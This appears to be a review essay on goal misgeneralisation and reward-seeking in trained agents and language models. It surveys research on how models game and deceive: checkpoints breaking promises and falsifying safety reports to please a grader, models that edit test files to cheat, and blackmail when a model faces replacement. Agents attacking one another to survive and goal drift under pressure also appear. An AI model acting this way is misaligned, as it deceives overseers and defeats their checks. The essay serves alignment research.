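Another example concerns whether trained agents pursue reward itself. Shah and colleagues used an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in a certain order by following a partner that knew the order. They then replaced the partner with one that always went to the wrong sphere. The agent's input included the reward it had just received, so it could detect each penalty, yet it kept following the partner and accumulating penalties. If it had been aiming at reward, it should have left the partner and looked for the right order itself.

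This is good evidence that training on reward does not always produce an agent that pursues reward, even when the agent can observe the reward. But the agent was trained on only one kind of task, in which following the partner was a reliable strategy. The arguments that agents will seek reward mostly concern capable agents with much broader training, so a test on a narrow agent can't refute them.

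Varied training corrected many of these mistakes. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But some tasks required more variation than others. An agent trained to find cheese in the corner of a maze kept heading for the corner until training placed the cheese across quite a large region.

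### Training on the situations that matter

Designers would like to know in advance how much variation is enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues approached this mathematically. They consider a *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use, and define the kind that separates a true goal from a proxy. Each possible arrangement of the environment is a *level*, and the definition uses two types:

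- In a *non-distinguishing* level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal.
- In a *distinguishing* level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy misses the best possible score on the true goal by more than some amount C.

Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the levels an agent encounters in training and a larger share β of those it encounters in use. For the delivery robot, a shift that starts with a full battery might be a non-distinguishing level, while one that starts at 5% might be a distinguishing level. The robot's battery was always full in training, so α was zero.

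Training rarely finds a perfect policy, so suppose it can stop at any policy whose average training score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if α is no larger than ε, one of these policies pursues the proxy perfectly in use and scores more than βC below the best possible there. For example, if α and ε are 0.01, β is 0.95 and C is 0.5, the policy scores within 0.01 of the best in training but more than 0.475 below it in use. The theorem shows only that training could stop at such a policy; whether it does depends on which policies the network learns easily.

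They propose training on *regret*, the best score possible in a level minus the score the agent achieved. As before, a robot with ten deliveries left and 5% charge earns 9 points if it docks first and none if it doesn't, so ignoring the charger gives it a regret of 9. If one shift in a thousand starts like this, ignoring the charger lowers the average score by only 0.009 points per shift, so ordinary training would do little to correct it. A second program, the *adversary*, could instead search for the levels with the most regret. It would keep choosing shifts with a low battery until the robot learned to dock.

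Choosing the levels with the lowest scores would work less well. Every robot scores zero on a shift without parcels, so an adversary that selects for low scores might choose such shifts repeatedly. The regret on these shifts is zero because no robot could have done better, so selecting for regret would exclude them.

*Minimax regret* training seeks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all levels the adversary could choose. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that, when the agent can observe the whole level, any policy within ε of this target is also within ε of the best average score in deployment, however common distinguishing levels become. The guarantee covers only levels available to the adversary and assumes a perfect adversary, although the researchers derive a weaker version for an imperfect one.

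The researchers tested approximations of this method in three grid worlds. In the first, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in a corner, and in the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. The third was a version of Keys and Chests in which most training levels had three keys and ten chests, while the test levels had ten keys and three chests. Between one in 100,000 and one in ten training levels were distinguishing levels, and the researchers also trained agents on no distinguishing levels and on only distinguishing levels.

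The comparison method, *domain randomisation*, draws training levels at random from a fixed mixture. One regret-based method, PLR, stores high-regret levels and trains on them repeatedly. Another, ACCEL, also slightly edits those levels to create similar ones.

| World | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomisation needed | Result of regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | Every version worked at 1%, and some worked with less |
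| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Worked with smaller shares than domain randomisation |
| Keys and Chests | About 10% | Worked well with exact regret, but ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it had to estimate regret |

Calculating regret requires the best possible score for each level. In one set of experiments, the researchers found this score by solving each level exactly. ACCEL then prevented most of the problem in every world, even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Nobody can calculate the best score for most real tasks, so the practical version used the highest score the agent had achieved in that level.

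This estimate failed in Keys and Chests because an agent rarely does well by chance in a maze with few chests. Until it does, its best score is low, so its estimated regret is low too, and the adversary moves on to other levels. The robot that never docks has the same problem. It would have no record of a good shift on a low battery, so an estimate based on its own record would show no regret.

The adversary also has to find distinguishing levels before it can repeat them. When training contained none, the methods in the main experiments failed, because ACCEL's edits could not turn other levels into distinguishing ones. In a further experiment, ACCEL could make such edits, and it then prevented goal misgeneralisation even when it started without any distinguishing levels. For the robot, this would mean letting the adversary change the battery's charge as well as the building.

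All of this relies on a reward that favours the true goal in the distinguishing levels. The delivery robot's reward favours charging while parcels remain, but after the last delivery a robot that stays away from the charger incurs no regret. Minimax regret training could therefore teach it to charge whenever it still has work to do and to let its battery run flat at the end of the day. The method can correct a wrong goal left over from earlier training, but not a reward that omits part of the robot's need to charge.

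### Goals that survive later training

An agent may also learn a new goal without losing an old one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach objects in small mazes. Each object had one of three colours and one of four shapes. The agents earned 1 point for reaching the right object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and another 96 trained on one object and then a second.

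Brown and Young then gave the agents two objects at a time and recorded which they reached first. The test objects included an extra colour and two extra shapes, making 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair. Training had never rewarded the agents for choosing between such pairs, so they might have behaved almost at random.

Their choices were quite consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, the way chess federations rate players. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This average covers about 298 agents, including others that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. It measures how consistent each agent's choices are with one another,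 not how well its training predicts them.

Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals after training on new ones. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds, much more than an agent trained only on the red cross. Across the two-stage agents in general, features that had appeared only in the first goal scored clearly higher than they did in comparable agents that never trained on them.

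When the two goals shared a feature, the first goal affected how the agent learned the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but learned to value the cross shape much less than an agent that had started with the red cross. This resembles blocking in rats. The agent could already reach the second goal partly by heading for anything red, so the cross shape added less.

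### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young devised the *latent policy gradient* method to predict these preferences from an agent's training history. They represent the agent's preferences as ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulate how training would change those numbers rather than the 4.8 million parameters of the real network.

In a simplified version, the value v of an object is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. The probability that the agent reaches the object, rather than nothing, is

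p = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

The simulation then raises the quantity

J = p + τh(p)

where h(p) is a measure of randomness that is highest when p is one half, and τ determines how much randomness counts. Without the second term, training would push the value up forever. With it, the value changes at a rate proportional to

(1 − τv) p(1 − p)

which reaches zero when v equals 1/τ. Training on an object therefore adjusts the values of its colour and shape until they add up to 1/τ, and then stops. It leaves other features as they were.

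Suppose τ is 0.5, so the values must add up to 2, and all features start at zero and change equally fast. Training gives the following results:

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the last case, red already has a value of 1 when the second stage begins. The red cross needs only one more unit of value, which its colour and shape share equally. The agent therefore values crosses half as much as it would have without the earlier training. It should prefer a blue diamond to a blue cross, although its most recent goal was a cross.

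The full method also lets features change at different speeds and affect one another. Brown and Young estimated these effects from the agents' choices. Crosses were the easiest feature to learn and black was the hardest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. If all values start at zero, their estimates imply that training on a red cross puts about two thirds of the object's value on its shape and one third on its colour. For a red diamond, slightly more than half of the value goes on the colour. Two agents that earn the same reward in training can therefore pursue different things elsewhere because one goal had a more noticeable shape.

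With 57 settings shared by all 298 agents, the method correctly predicted which object an agent would favour in 87.71% of cases that were not near ties. A version that considered only the latest goal was correct in 77.28%. Without the episodes in which an agent reached neither object, the figures fall to 79.03% and 71.69%. These four figures come from the agents that Brown and Young used to estimate the settings, but the method did almost as well, by their main measure of error, on agents they had held back.

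Even when Brown and Young estimated the settings using only agents with one stage of training, the method predicted the preferences of agents with two stages far better than chance. The order of training mattered less than its content. A version that treated the two stages as simultaneous was nearly as accurate, although reversing their order could clearly change an agent's preferences when the two goals shared a feature.

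The evidence comes from one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, with only one training run per agent. The preference for shape over colour probably depends on the type of network. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which suits coloured shapes better than a goal like honesty.

In the simplest two-stage training, the first object never appeared during the second stage, so an agent that still wanted it lost no reward. These experiments therefore show that old goals can survive when later training doesn't involve them, but not that they resist attempts to remove them. Brown and Young's equations suggest a way to remove them. If a worthless object is in the maze during training, the simulation lowers the value of its features whenever the agent might choose it over the goal. Similarly, if the robot's operators retrained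 it to use lifts in a building without chargers, its learned aversion to chargers would probably remain. To change that, they would have to include chargers in the new training and reward the robot for using them when its battery was low.

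## Whether language models change what they pursue when their beliefs or internal states change

The maze agents that Brown and Young studied have few internal variables that researchers can alter. Language models have many more, because they can hold beliefs about the world, themselves and whoever is scoring them. Researchers have changed models' beliefs by training them on invented documents, told them that they were running out of energy, altered the activity of their artificial neurons, and given them a long record of past actions to continue.

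If a model behaves differently after its beliefs or internal state change, its aim may have changed, or it may have kept its aim and found another way to pursue it, lost track of the task, or started to play a character who would behave in the new way. Researchers can check whether the model can still do the task in other conditions, and whether changing only the story, and not the internal state, has the same effect.

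### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

The simplest test for reward-seeking would be to tell a model what its grader rewards and see what it does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 that failed such a test. The model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

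However, capable models can recognise such tests. In another example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and wrote code in the user's style. One model sided with the user because it reasoned that graders would reward this, so choosing what the user wants can also be reward-seeking. A model's written reasoning may not reveal reward-seeking either. On tests designed to detect it, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

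The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through training. Another language model wrote articles, memos, transcripts and other documents set in a world where, for example, OpenAI's grader prefers a particular style of code. Each set contained about 4,600 documents and ten million *tokens*, the words and word fragments that language models process. The researchers then trained the original models to predict this text, much as in pretraining. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed an AI acting on that information, because the models might have copied the AI's behaviour.

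Most of the tests used style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. In early trials, the researchers told a model only one party's preference, which did not work. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read documents in which European Union law favoured one style. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns what the grader rewards could infer that users want the same thing and write in that style to please them.

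To rule this out, the researchers put the grader in conflict with another party. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader wants a feature f and the other party wants its opposite. They trained a second copy on the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = R(grader wants f, other party wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, other party wants f)

where R is how often the model's code has feature f. If the first copy uses double quotation marks 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties, or gave them equal weight, would have a gap of zero. A negative gap would mean that the model sided with the other party.

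The other party was the community of people who use AI coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, or an invented EU law. The law served as a control, since it has little relevance to a programming model. The researchers also converted each rate to log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), because a rate near 0% or 100% can move only slightly closer to that limit. A rise from 50% to 60% adds about 0.4 on this scale, while a rise from 90% to 99% adds about 2.4.

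### Models with a known aim

To check that the method did not always point to the grader, Højmark and colleagues tested it on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points.

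It did less well with the version that pleased users, which on average slightly favoured the grader in three other kinds of task. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the extra training shifted it towards users without fully reversing that preference. How much the gap differs between two versions of a model is therefore more informative than the size of any one gap. If the documents about the grader were more convincing than the others, this could inflate a single gap, but it would not explain why one version had a larger gap than another.

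The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, which had earned reward on programming tasks by editing the files that tested their work. On short tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer, the gap was 2 points before this training and 15 after. Redwood Research independently had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to seek reward more strongly than Kimi had.

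The documents never mentioned editing test files, and details such as quotation marks have nothing to do with that trick. So the models had apparently learned something more general, as the behavioural selection model would predict. A collection of narrow habits would not explain why a model that had learned to edit test files also followed a grader's taste in code more closely.

### How o3 changed during training

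The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that trained o3's capabilities without safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three style features and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 kinds of programming task.

The average gap in the grader's favour rose from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little, which suggests that the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to anything in the documents. The rise was clear on short programming tasks and on a task that involved a promise. It was weaker and less consistent on two other tasks, possibly because the models recalled the documents less often in them.

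The test of honesty described earlier used the same method with a more serious conflict. The model needed a tool to finish a programming task, but could get the tool only by promising its supervisor not to use it. The table shows how often the model broke that promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
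|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a safety report, showed the same pattern. In a transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leadership would regard a broken commitment as a failure even if the task succeeded. After reasoning that the grader would run tests on the code, it made the promise and broke it.

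Before this training, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewards finished tasks, so the documents did not make an honest model dishonest. Learning the opposite belief nearly stopped it from breaking promises. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because they all discussed honesty and brought it to mind.

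The late checkpoint could finish the task or keep its word, depending on what it believed, so lost competence can't explain these results. They fit a model that aims to do what the grader rewards in both conditions but has a different belief about what that is in each. Such a model adjusts to a new reward at once, but its honesty is not robust.

This is stronger evidence about reward-seeking in capable agents than the result from the narrowly trained agent that kept following a bad partner. But the study does not establish why the o3 checkpoints followed the grader. They may have wanted its approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking.

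The evidence about o3 comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Safety training might have changed the result, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Something the researchers did not test, such as OpenAI's published specification for its models, might also influence o3 more than the grader does.

Most of the figures come from one training run per condition. When the researchers repeated one condition five times with a smaller model and an earlier version of the method, the final rates differed by four points. But the five sets of documents overlapped heavily, so this probably understates the variation between runs. A gap of zero on a new model would be hard to interpret, because the model might not seek reward or might have failed to recall the documents.

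### An energy level that the model reads about

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave language models something closer to a bodily need than a belief about a grader is. They placed agents, each controlled by a language model, on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used 2 units of energy and staying still used 1, while a square with food supplied 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. At every step, the model received the agent's energy level and a description of its surroundings, then chose an action. Agents could also share energy with others or kill them and take theirs.

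The prompt contained no instruction to survive. In one experiment, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food. The researchers recorded how often one attacked the other, then repeated the test after adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the model was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Trials with an attack, usual prompt | Trials with an attack, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|
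| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| Five other models | 0% | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the other five models, shared energy in 83.3% of trials with the usual prompt and in every trial with the game prompt. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five trials to one, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

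Masumori and Ikegami interpret the fall in GPT-4o's attacks as evidence that the attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct rather than strategic play. Role-play explains the fall at least as well. The extra sentence changed the story but not the agent's energy, its surroundings or the consequences of its actions. The prompt also mentioned dying and killing and asked the model to describe its "thoughts and feelings", which all encourage it to write as a character in danger. However, the researchers found similar behaviour when they removed the word "kill".

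In another experiment, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. When the path was safe, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied every time. When they had to cross a poisonous area and the prompt warned that stepping on it would soon kill them, each complied 33.3% of the time. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time in both conditions.

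The three models that held back could follow the instruction, since they had done so on the safe path. But this experiment changed the danger rather than the agent's internal state. The experiment with two starving agents doesn't isolate internal state either, because it had no version where the same two agents met when both had plenty of energy. A proper revaluation test would keep the prompt and surroundings the same and change only the energy level.

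Competence can also affect such tests. All the models gathered two to three times as much energy when the prompt listed the coordinates of nearby food as when it showed the same information as a map made of text characters. A model that runs out of energy when given the map may therefore be as motivated to get food as one that does well with coordinates.

The energy level belongs to a character in a story, and when it reaches zero, the program removes the character without changing the model's weights. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that models learn survival behaviour from human writing, which is full of people trying to stay alive. This seems likely, and it would mean the behaviour depends on what kind of story the model takes itself to be in. A delivery robot controlled by such a model might drive to its charger at 5% because characters in its position usually would. That could work well,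 but the robot might not recharge in time if its instructions suggested a different kind of character.

### Holding two levels steady

To survive, an agent only has to avoid running out of what it needs, but homeostasis also requires it to stop when it has enough. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models could keep to the kind of satiable objective that Pihlakas recommends when given only a description of it.

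The researchers tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in trials of 100 steps. At each step, the model read the current level of one or two internal variables and chose how much to consume. The levels also rose and fell at random. After each choice, the model read its reward, which fell if a level was too high or too low. The reward was only text and did not train the model.

Both models mostly kept a single variable near its target, but with two variables they often let one rise without limit and neglected the other, usually after a period of success. In one trial, GPT-4o mini had both variables within four units of their targets at step 41, but by step 98 one was 229 units above its target.

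In another trial, GPT-4o mini started to consume more at every step. It took 15 units of one resource at step 31, 20 at step 32 and 25 at step 33. By step 99 it was taking 325 units, and the resource level was almost 11,000 units above its target. The net rise between steps 33 and 99 equals 60 increments of five in 66 steps. The model seems to have been continuing a number sequence more than responding to its reward, which kept getting worse.

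A related test had no upper target. The model divided ten units between two goals at each step, and further progress on either goal brought diminishing rewards, so a balanced split was best. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with fairly even splits, then gave the first goal 6, 7, 8 and 9 units in turn. From step 11 to the end, it gave that goal all ten units. A hint about the need for balance helped considerably, but some trials still failed.

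Pihlakas and Kuriakose emphasise that the models failed long before filling their *context window*, the amount of text a model can consider at once. They suggest that the models imitate their own recent actions, fall back on maximising when confused, or drift into an internal state that resembles stress or boredom. They leave open whether the failures reflect the models' tendencies or the limits of their ability.

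The steady sequences suggest that the model was imitating its earlier choices. If its aim had changed to maximizing one resource, it could have taken a large amount at once instead of adding five units each time. An experimenter could test this by giving a fresh copy of the model the same resource levels without the record of those choices. If the copy returned to the targets, the record would be the cause. The results do not seem to require a new aim, and role-play does not explain them well.

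These results show that describing a need to a model, even with a correct reward at every step, may not be enough to make it keep serving that need. They do not count against homeostatic reinforcement learning, because the models had only read about the reward and had not learned from it. Both models are old and small by current standards, so newer ones may do better.

### Changing activations directly

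None of these experiments measured what was happening inside the models. In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of patterns of activation in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions. They started with 171 words such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion. The researchers averaged the model's activations across the stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average across all emotions to get a pattern specific to that emotion.

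The patterns responded to meaning rather than to particular words. In a prompt where a user claimed to have taken a painkiller, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker as the claimed dose rose to dangerous levels, although only the number changed.

The researchers then *steered* the model by adding a pattern to its activations while it worked. In one experiment, the model chose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, ranging from helping people to defrauding them, and the researchers used its choices to give each activity a chess-style score. Steering with the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would win about 77% of its comparisons with "blissful"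 steering and 15% with "hostile" steering.

This resembles the effect of κ in incentive salience theory, except that the researchers added each pattern only while the model was reading about particular activities. Hunger changes the appeal of every cue for food, whereas this intervention was more like marking certain options as pleasant. The model also chose between descriptions of activities, and might not have put more effort into doing them.

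Other experiments examined harmful behaviour. In one set of fictional scenarios, a model acting as an office assistant learned that it was about to be replaced by another AI and that it had information it could use for blackmail. According to Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of cases. Steering with "desperate" raised this rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

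The same two patterns affected cheating on programming tasks whose requirements the model could not honestly meet. Without steering, the "desperate" pattern grew stronger after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the problem, and faded once the tests passed. Steering with the "desperate" pattern made the model cheat more often, sometimes with no sign of emotion in its written reasoning.

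These results show that an internal state can change what a model does while its task stays the same, but it is harder to tell whether the model's aim changed. In the programming tasks, the model may have kept the aim of passing the tests and become more willing to cheat. In the blackmail scenarios, a moderate amount of the anger pattern made blackmail more common, but with a large amount the model revealed the secret to the whole company and so lost its leverage. It may have switched to a different aim, such as revenge, or it may have planned worse.

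Anthropic explains the behaviour partly as role-play, and its summary compares the model to a method actor whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. The patterns come mostly from pretraining on human writing, and later training changes when they become active. The behaviour is still real, because the assistant that people use is also a character the model has learned to play. But this explanation suggests that the effect of a state depends partly on how people in stories behave when they are desperate or calm.

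The patterns also differ in duration from bodily states such as hunger, which persists when a rat looks at something else. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of persistent neural activity that encodes the assistant's emotional state. The patterns mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, including the emotions of other characters. The model can still track the assistant's emotions by looking back at earlier text, but it may have to work out its state again from that text.

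During a long programming session, Claude's "desperate" pattern became active when it noticed that it was using up its token budget, a situation similar to the robot's low battery. A model can therefore respond internally to a resource that its work depends on, unlike the energy in a simulated grid. The example does not show whether this response helped Claude use the remaining tokens better or made it more likely to take shortcuts. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that models also represent hunger and fatigue, but they focused on emotions because these influence the assistant's behaviour more often.

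Steering can also test beliefs about grading. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found Claude Fable 5 distinguishes internally between environments that are easier and harder to exploit for reward. Steering against its representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training, so some of its success in training seems to have depended on that representation. This supports the study of o3 with a different model and method, although a model could also use information about a grader to work out what its developers want.

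### Long records of past actions

A language model working as an agent usually rereads its instructions and a record of what it has done before each new action. This record is a kind of internal state, and it grows as the agent works. *Goal drift* is a gradual departure from the goal in the instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in four models that each managed the investments of a fictional company. The instructed goal was either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and the two goals called for different stocks.

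One experiment used news articles and emails from people with an interest in the company to pressure the model towards the other goal. None of the messages directly told the model to change its goal. The drift score was how much the share of its budget that the model invested in the right stocks fell under pressure. If the model invested 80% correctly without pressure and 60% with pressure, the score was 0.2.

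When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, scores reached between 0.51 and 0.93. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted most. All the models drifted much less when the instructions told them to pursue profit alone and ignore emissions. Messages caused more drift when they appealed to helpfulness or to avoiding harm. Much of this drift may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of vague instructions, since a fund manager who receives complaints from stakeholders might conclude that the stakeholders want something other than profit.

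In a second experiment, the models had instructions to pursue profit first, as a step towards reducing emissions, and to switch to the emissions goal once the fund reached a certain size. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the models drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right stocks, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few of the wrong stocks it already owned.

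To find the cause of the drift, the researchers replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions was not the main problem. They then restored the messages to the model but replaced its replies with a random string of characters. Models that had drifted more in the original experiment also did worse in this test, apparently because they copied the meaningless replies. This suggests that models drift mainly by repeating the pattern of their past actions, which would also explain the number sequences in Pihlakas and Kuriakose's trials. Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

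*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the first experiment with newer models and stricter instructions. Under pressure for 30 steps, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other new models barely drifted. The researchers then had the new models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, although neither had drifted alone. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal.

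In some cases the models had the right goal but did not fully act on it. After a long first phase in which GPT-4o mini had bought environmentally friendly stocks, most of the new models recognised that the goal was now profit. They spent each new budget correctly but did not sell the old stocks. Suppose a fund has 100 units in the wrong stocks and puts 10 new units a quarter into the right ones. After ten quarters, half of its money is still in the wrong stocks, although every new purchase was correct. A drift score alone would not show whether a model had the wrong goal or failed to fully act on the right one.

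Unclear instructions can produce the same result. When the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held, GPT-5 mini no longer drifted after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Most of the other models improved slightly or not at all.

The experiment closest to a revaluation test changed the goal itself. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, Menon and colleagues edited its original instructions, without announcing the change, so that the goal was to minimise emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it answers. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The researchers could not tell whether these two had failed to detect the new instructions or had given more weight to the record of their earlier work.

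The models that kept pursuing the old goal resemble rats that keep pressing a lever for a food they no longer want. The rats' habits are stored in their brains, but the models' weights did not change during the experiment, so their past affected them only through the text record they reread at every step. A fresh copy given the new instructions without that record would presumably have pursued the new goal. This kind of persistence should therefore be much easier to remove than a preference that training has put into the weights.

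Resistance to drift does not seem to be a single trait. In a separate test, the instructions set one goal and a user immediately asked for the other. Qwen3-235B followed the original instructions more often than any model except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini, yet it was among the most likely to inherit drift. The Gemini models usually did what the user asked, although they had switched perfectly when the instructions themselves changed. Recovery also depended on the task. Most models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini when they had to order a queue in a simulated emergency room, where the simpler choices may have made it easier to return to the goal.

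*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models on three pairs of conflicting values. The models readily broke an instruction that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to act against those values. Imitation alone would not explain this asymmetry. Comments in the code could push the models to break instructions, and violations tended to become more common as the work went on. An attacker could exploit this by inventing a security concern to justify ignoring an instruction. The study's causal analysis is limited, but its results suggest that a long record of work can bring out preferences a model already had, as well as lead it to copy its earlier actions.

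## How far the animal evidence applies to AI systems

Rats that were short of salt for the first time approached a salt cue they had always avoided. Researchers have not yet given an AI agent a comparable test, and the implications of the rats' behavior for AI depend on whether training corresponds to a rat's own lifetime or to the evolution of its species. Under the first comparison, the rats wanted salt in a state that their training had left out. Under the second, their training had included that state, because many of their ancestors must have run short of salt.

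### The genome as a programmer's code

In the 2020 essay on salt-starved rats, Byrnes compared the genome to a designer "trying" to install the goal of eating salt when salt is short. The genome succeeded before the rat had ever been short of salt. It can't contain instructions about levers, which didn't exist while rats were evolving, so an inherited rule must have attached to something the rat had learned. A programmer who could do the same could motivate the delivery robot to recharge at 5% battery, whatever its charger looked like.

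Byrnes develops the comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*:

| In an animal | In an AI |
|---|---|
| Genome | The code that programmers write to train and run the agent |
| Learning during life | Training |
| How the adult thinks and acts | How the trained agent behaves |

The table does not include evolution because Byrnes expects engineers to design a humanlike AI's learning algorithm themselves, as they have designed nearly every learning algorithm so far. Automated search is good at finding programs that run quickly but are too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on a few general principles and can take weeks to run, so testing millions of them would take an enormous amount of computation.

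The comparison shows only what programmers could do. Byrnes expects them to ignore most of the brain's reward system, since an AI has no heart rate to regulate, and to start with whatever reward is easy to write. Byrnes has no idea whether an AI designed this way would be easier to make safe than one found by automated search.

What an agent learns can also override a built-in rule. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their learned values override an innate reward system that would favour the drug. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that makes the drug less rewarding. That seems sensible for the person, but a robot's designers wouldn't want it to disable its own low-battery signal.

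### Evolution as the training process

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) discusses trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective. It examines how that objective might differ from the *loss function*, the score that training is meant to reduce. Evolution is a possible example, which the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used in a comment on Byrnes's essay.

Yudkowsky argued that natural selection favoured rats that passed on their genes, but that rats have no concept of reproductive fitness. They have complicated machinery that, among other things, makes the thought of salt attractive when they lack it. People see this as a simple goal because their own brains work in much the same way. A programmer who had chosen fitness as the objective would find the result bizarre.

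The difference matters when eating salt doesn't help a rat reproduce, because the rat still follows the taste of salt and its brain's signals of a shortage. In the same way, a robot selected for making deliveries might come to want contact with a charger instead of a usable battery.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that the state the rats imagined resembled states that earlier rats had experienced. On this view, relevant training preceded the rats' success in the salt experiment, much as it did in the grid with monsters and shields, where agents learned when shields were useful if their training included long periods without monsters. The delivery robot has had no such training, because its battery was always full.

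*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution has no goals for animals to have failed to adopt. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, also stress that evolution does not aim at anything. But Yudkowsky's comparison needs only a criterion that determined which genes spread. A greater weakness of the comparison is that evolution changed brains indirectly, through genes, whereas training directly adjusts the network that acts. Evolution therefore shows that selecting for one thing can produce an agent that wants another, but not how often AI training will produce such an agent.

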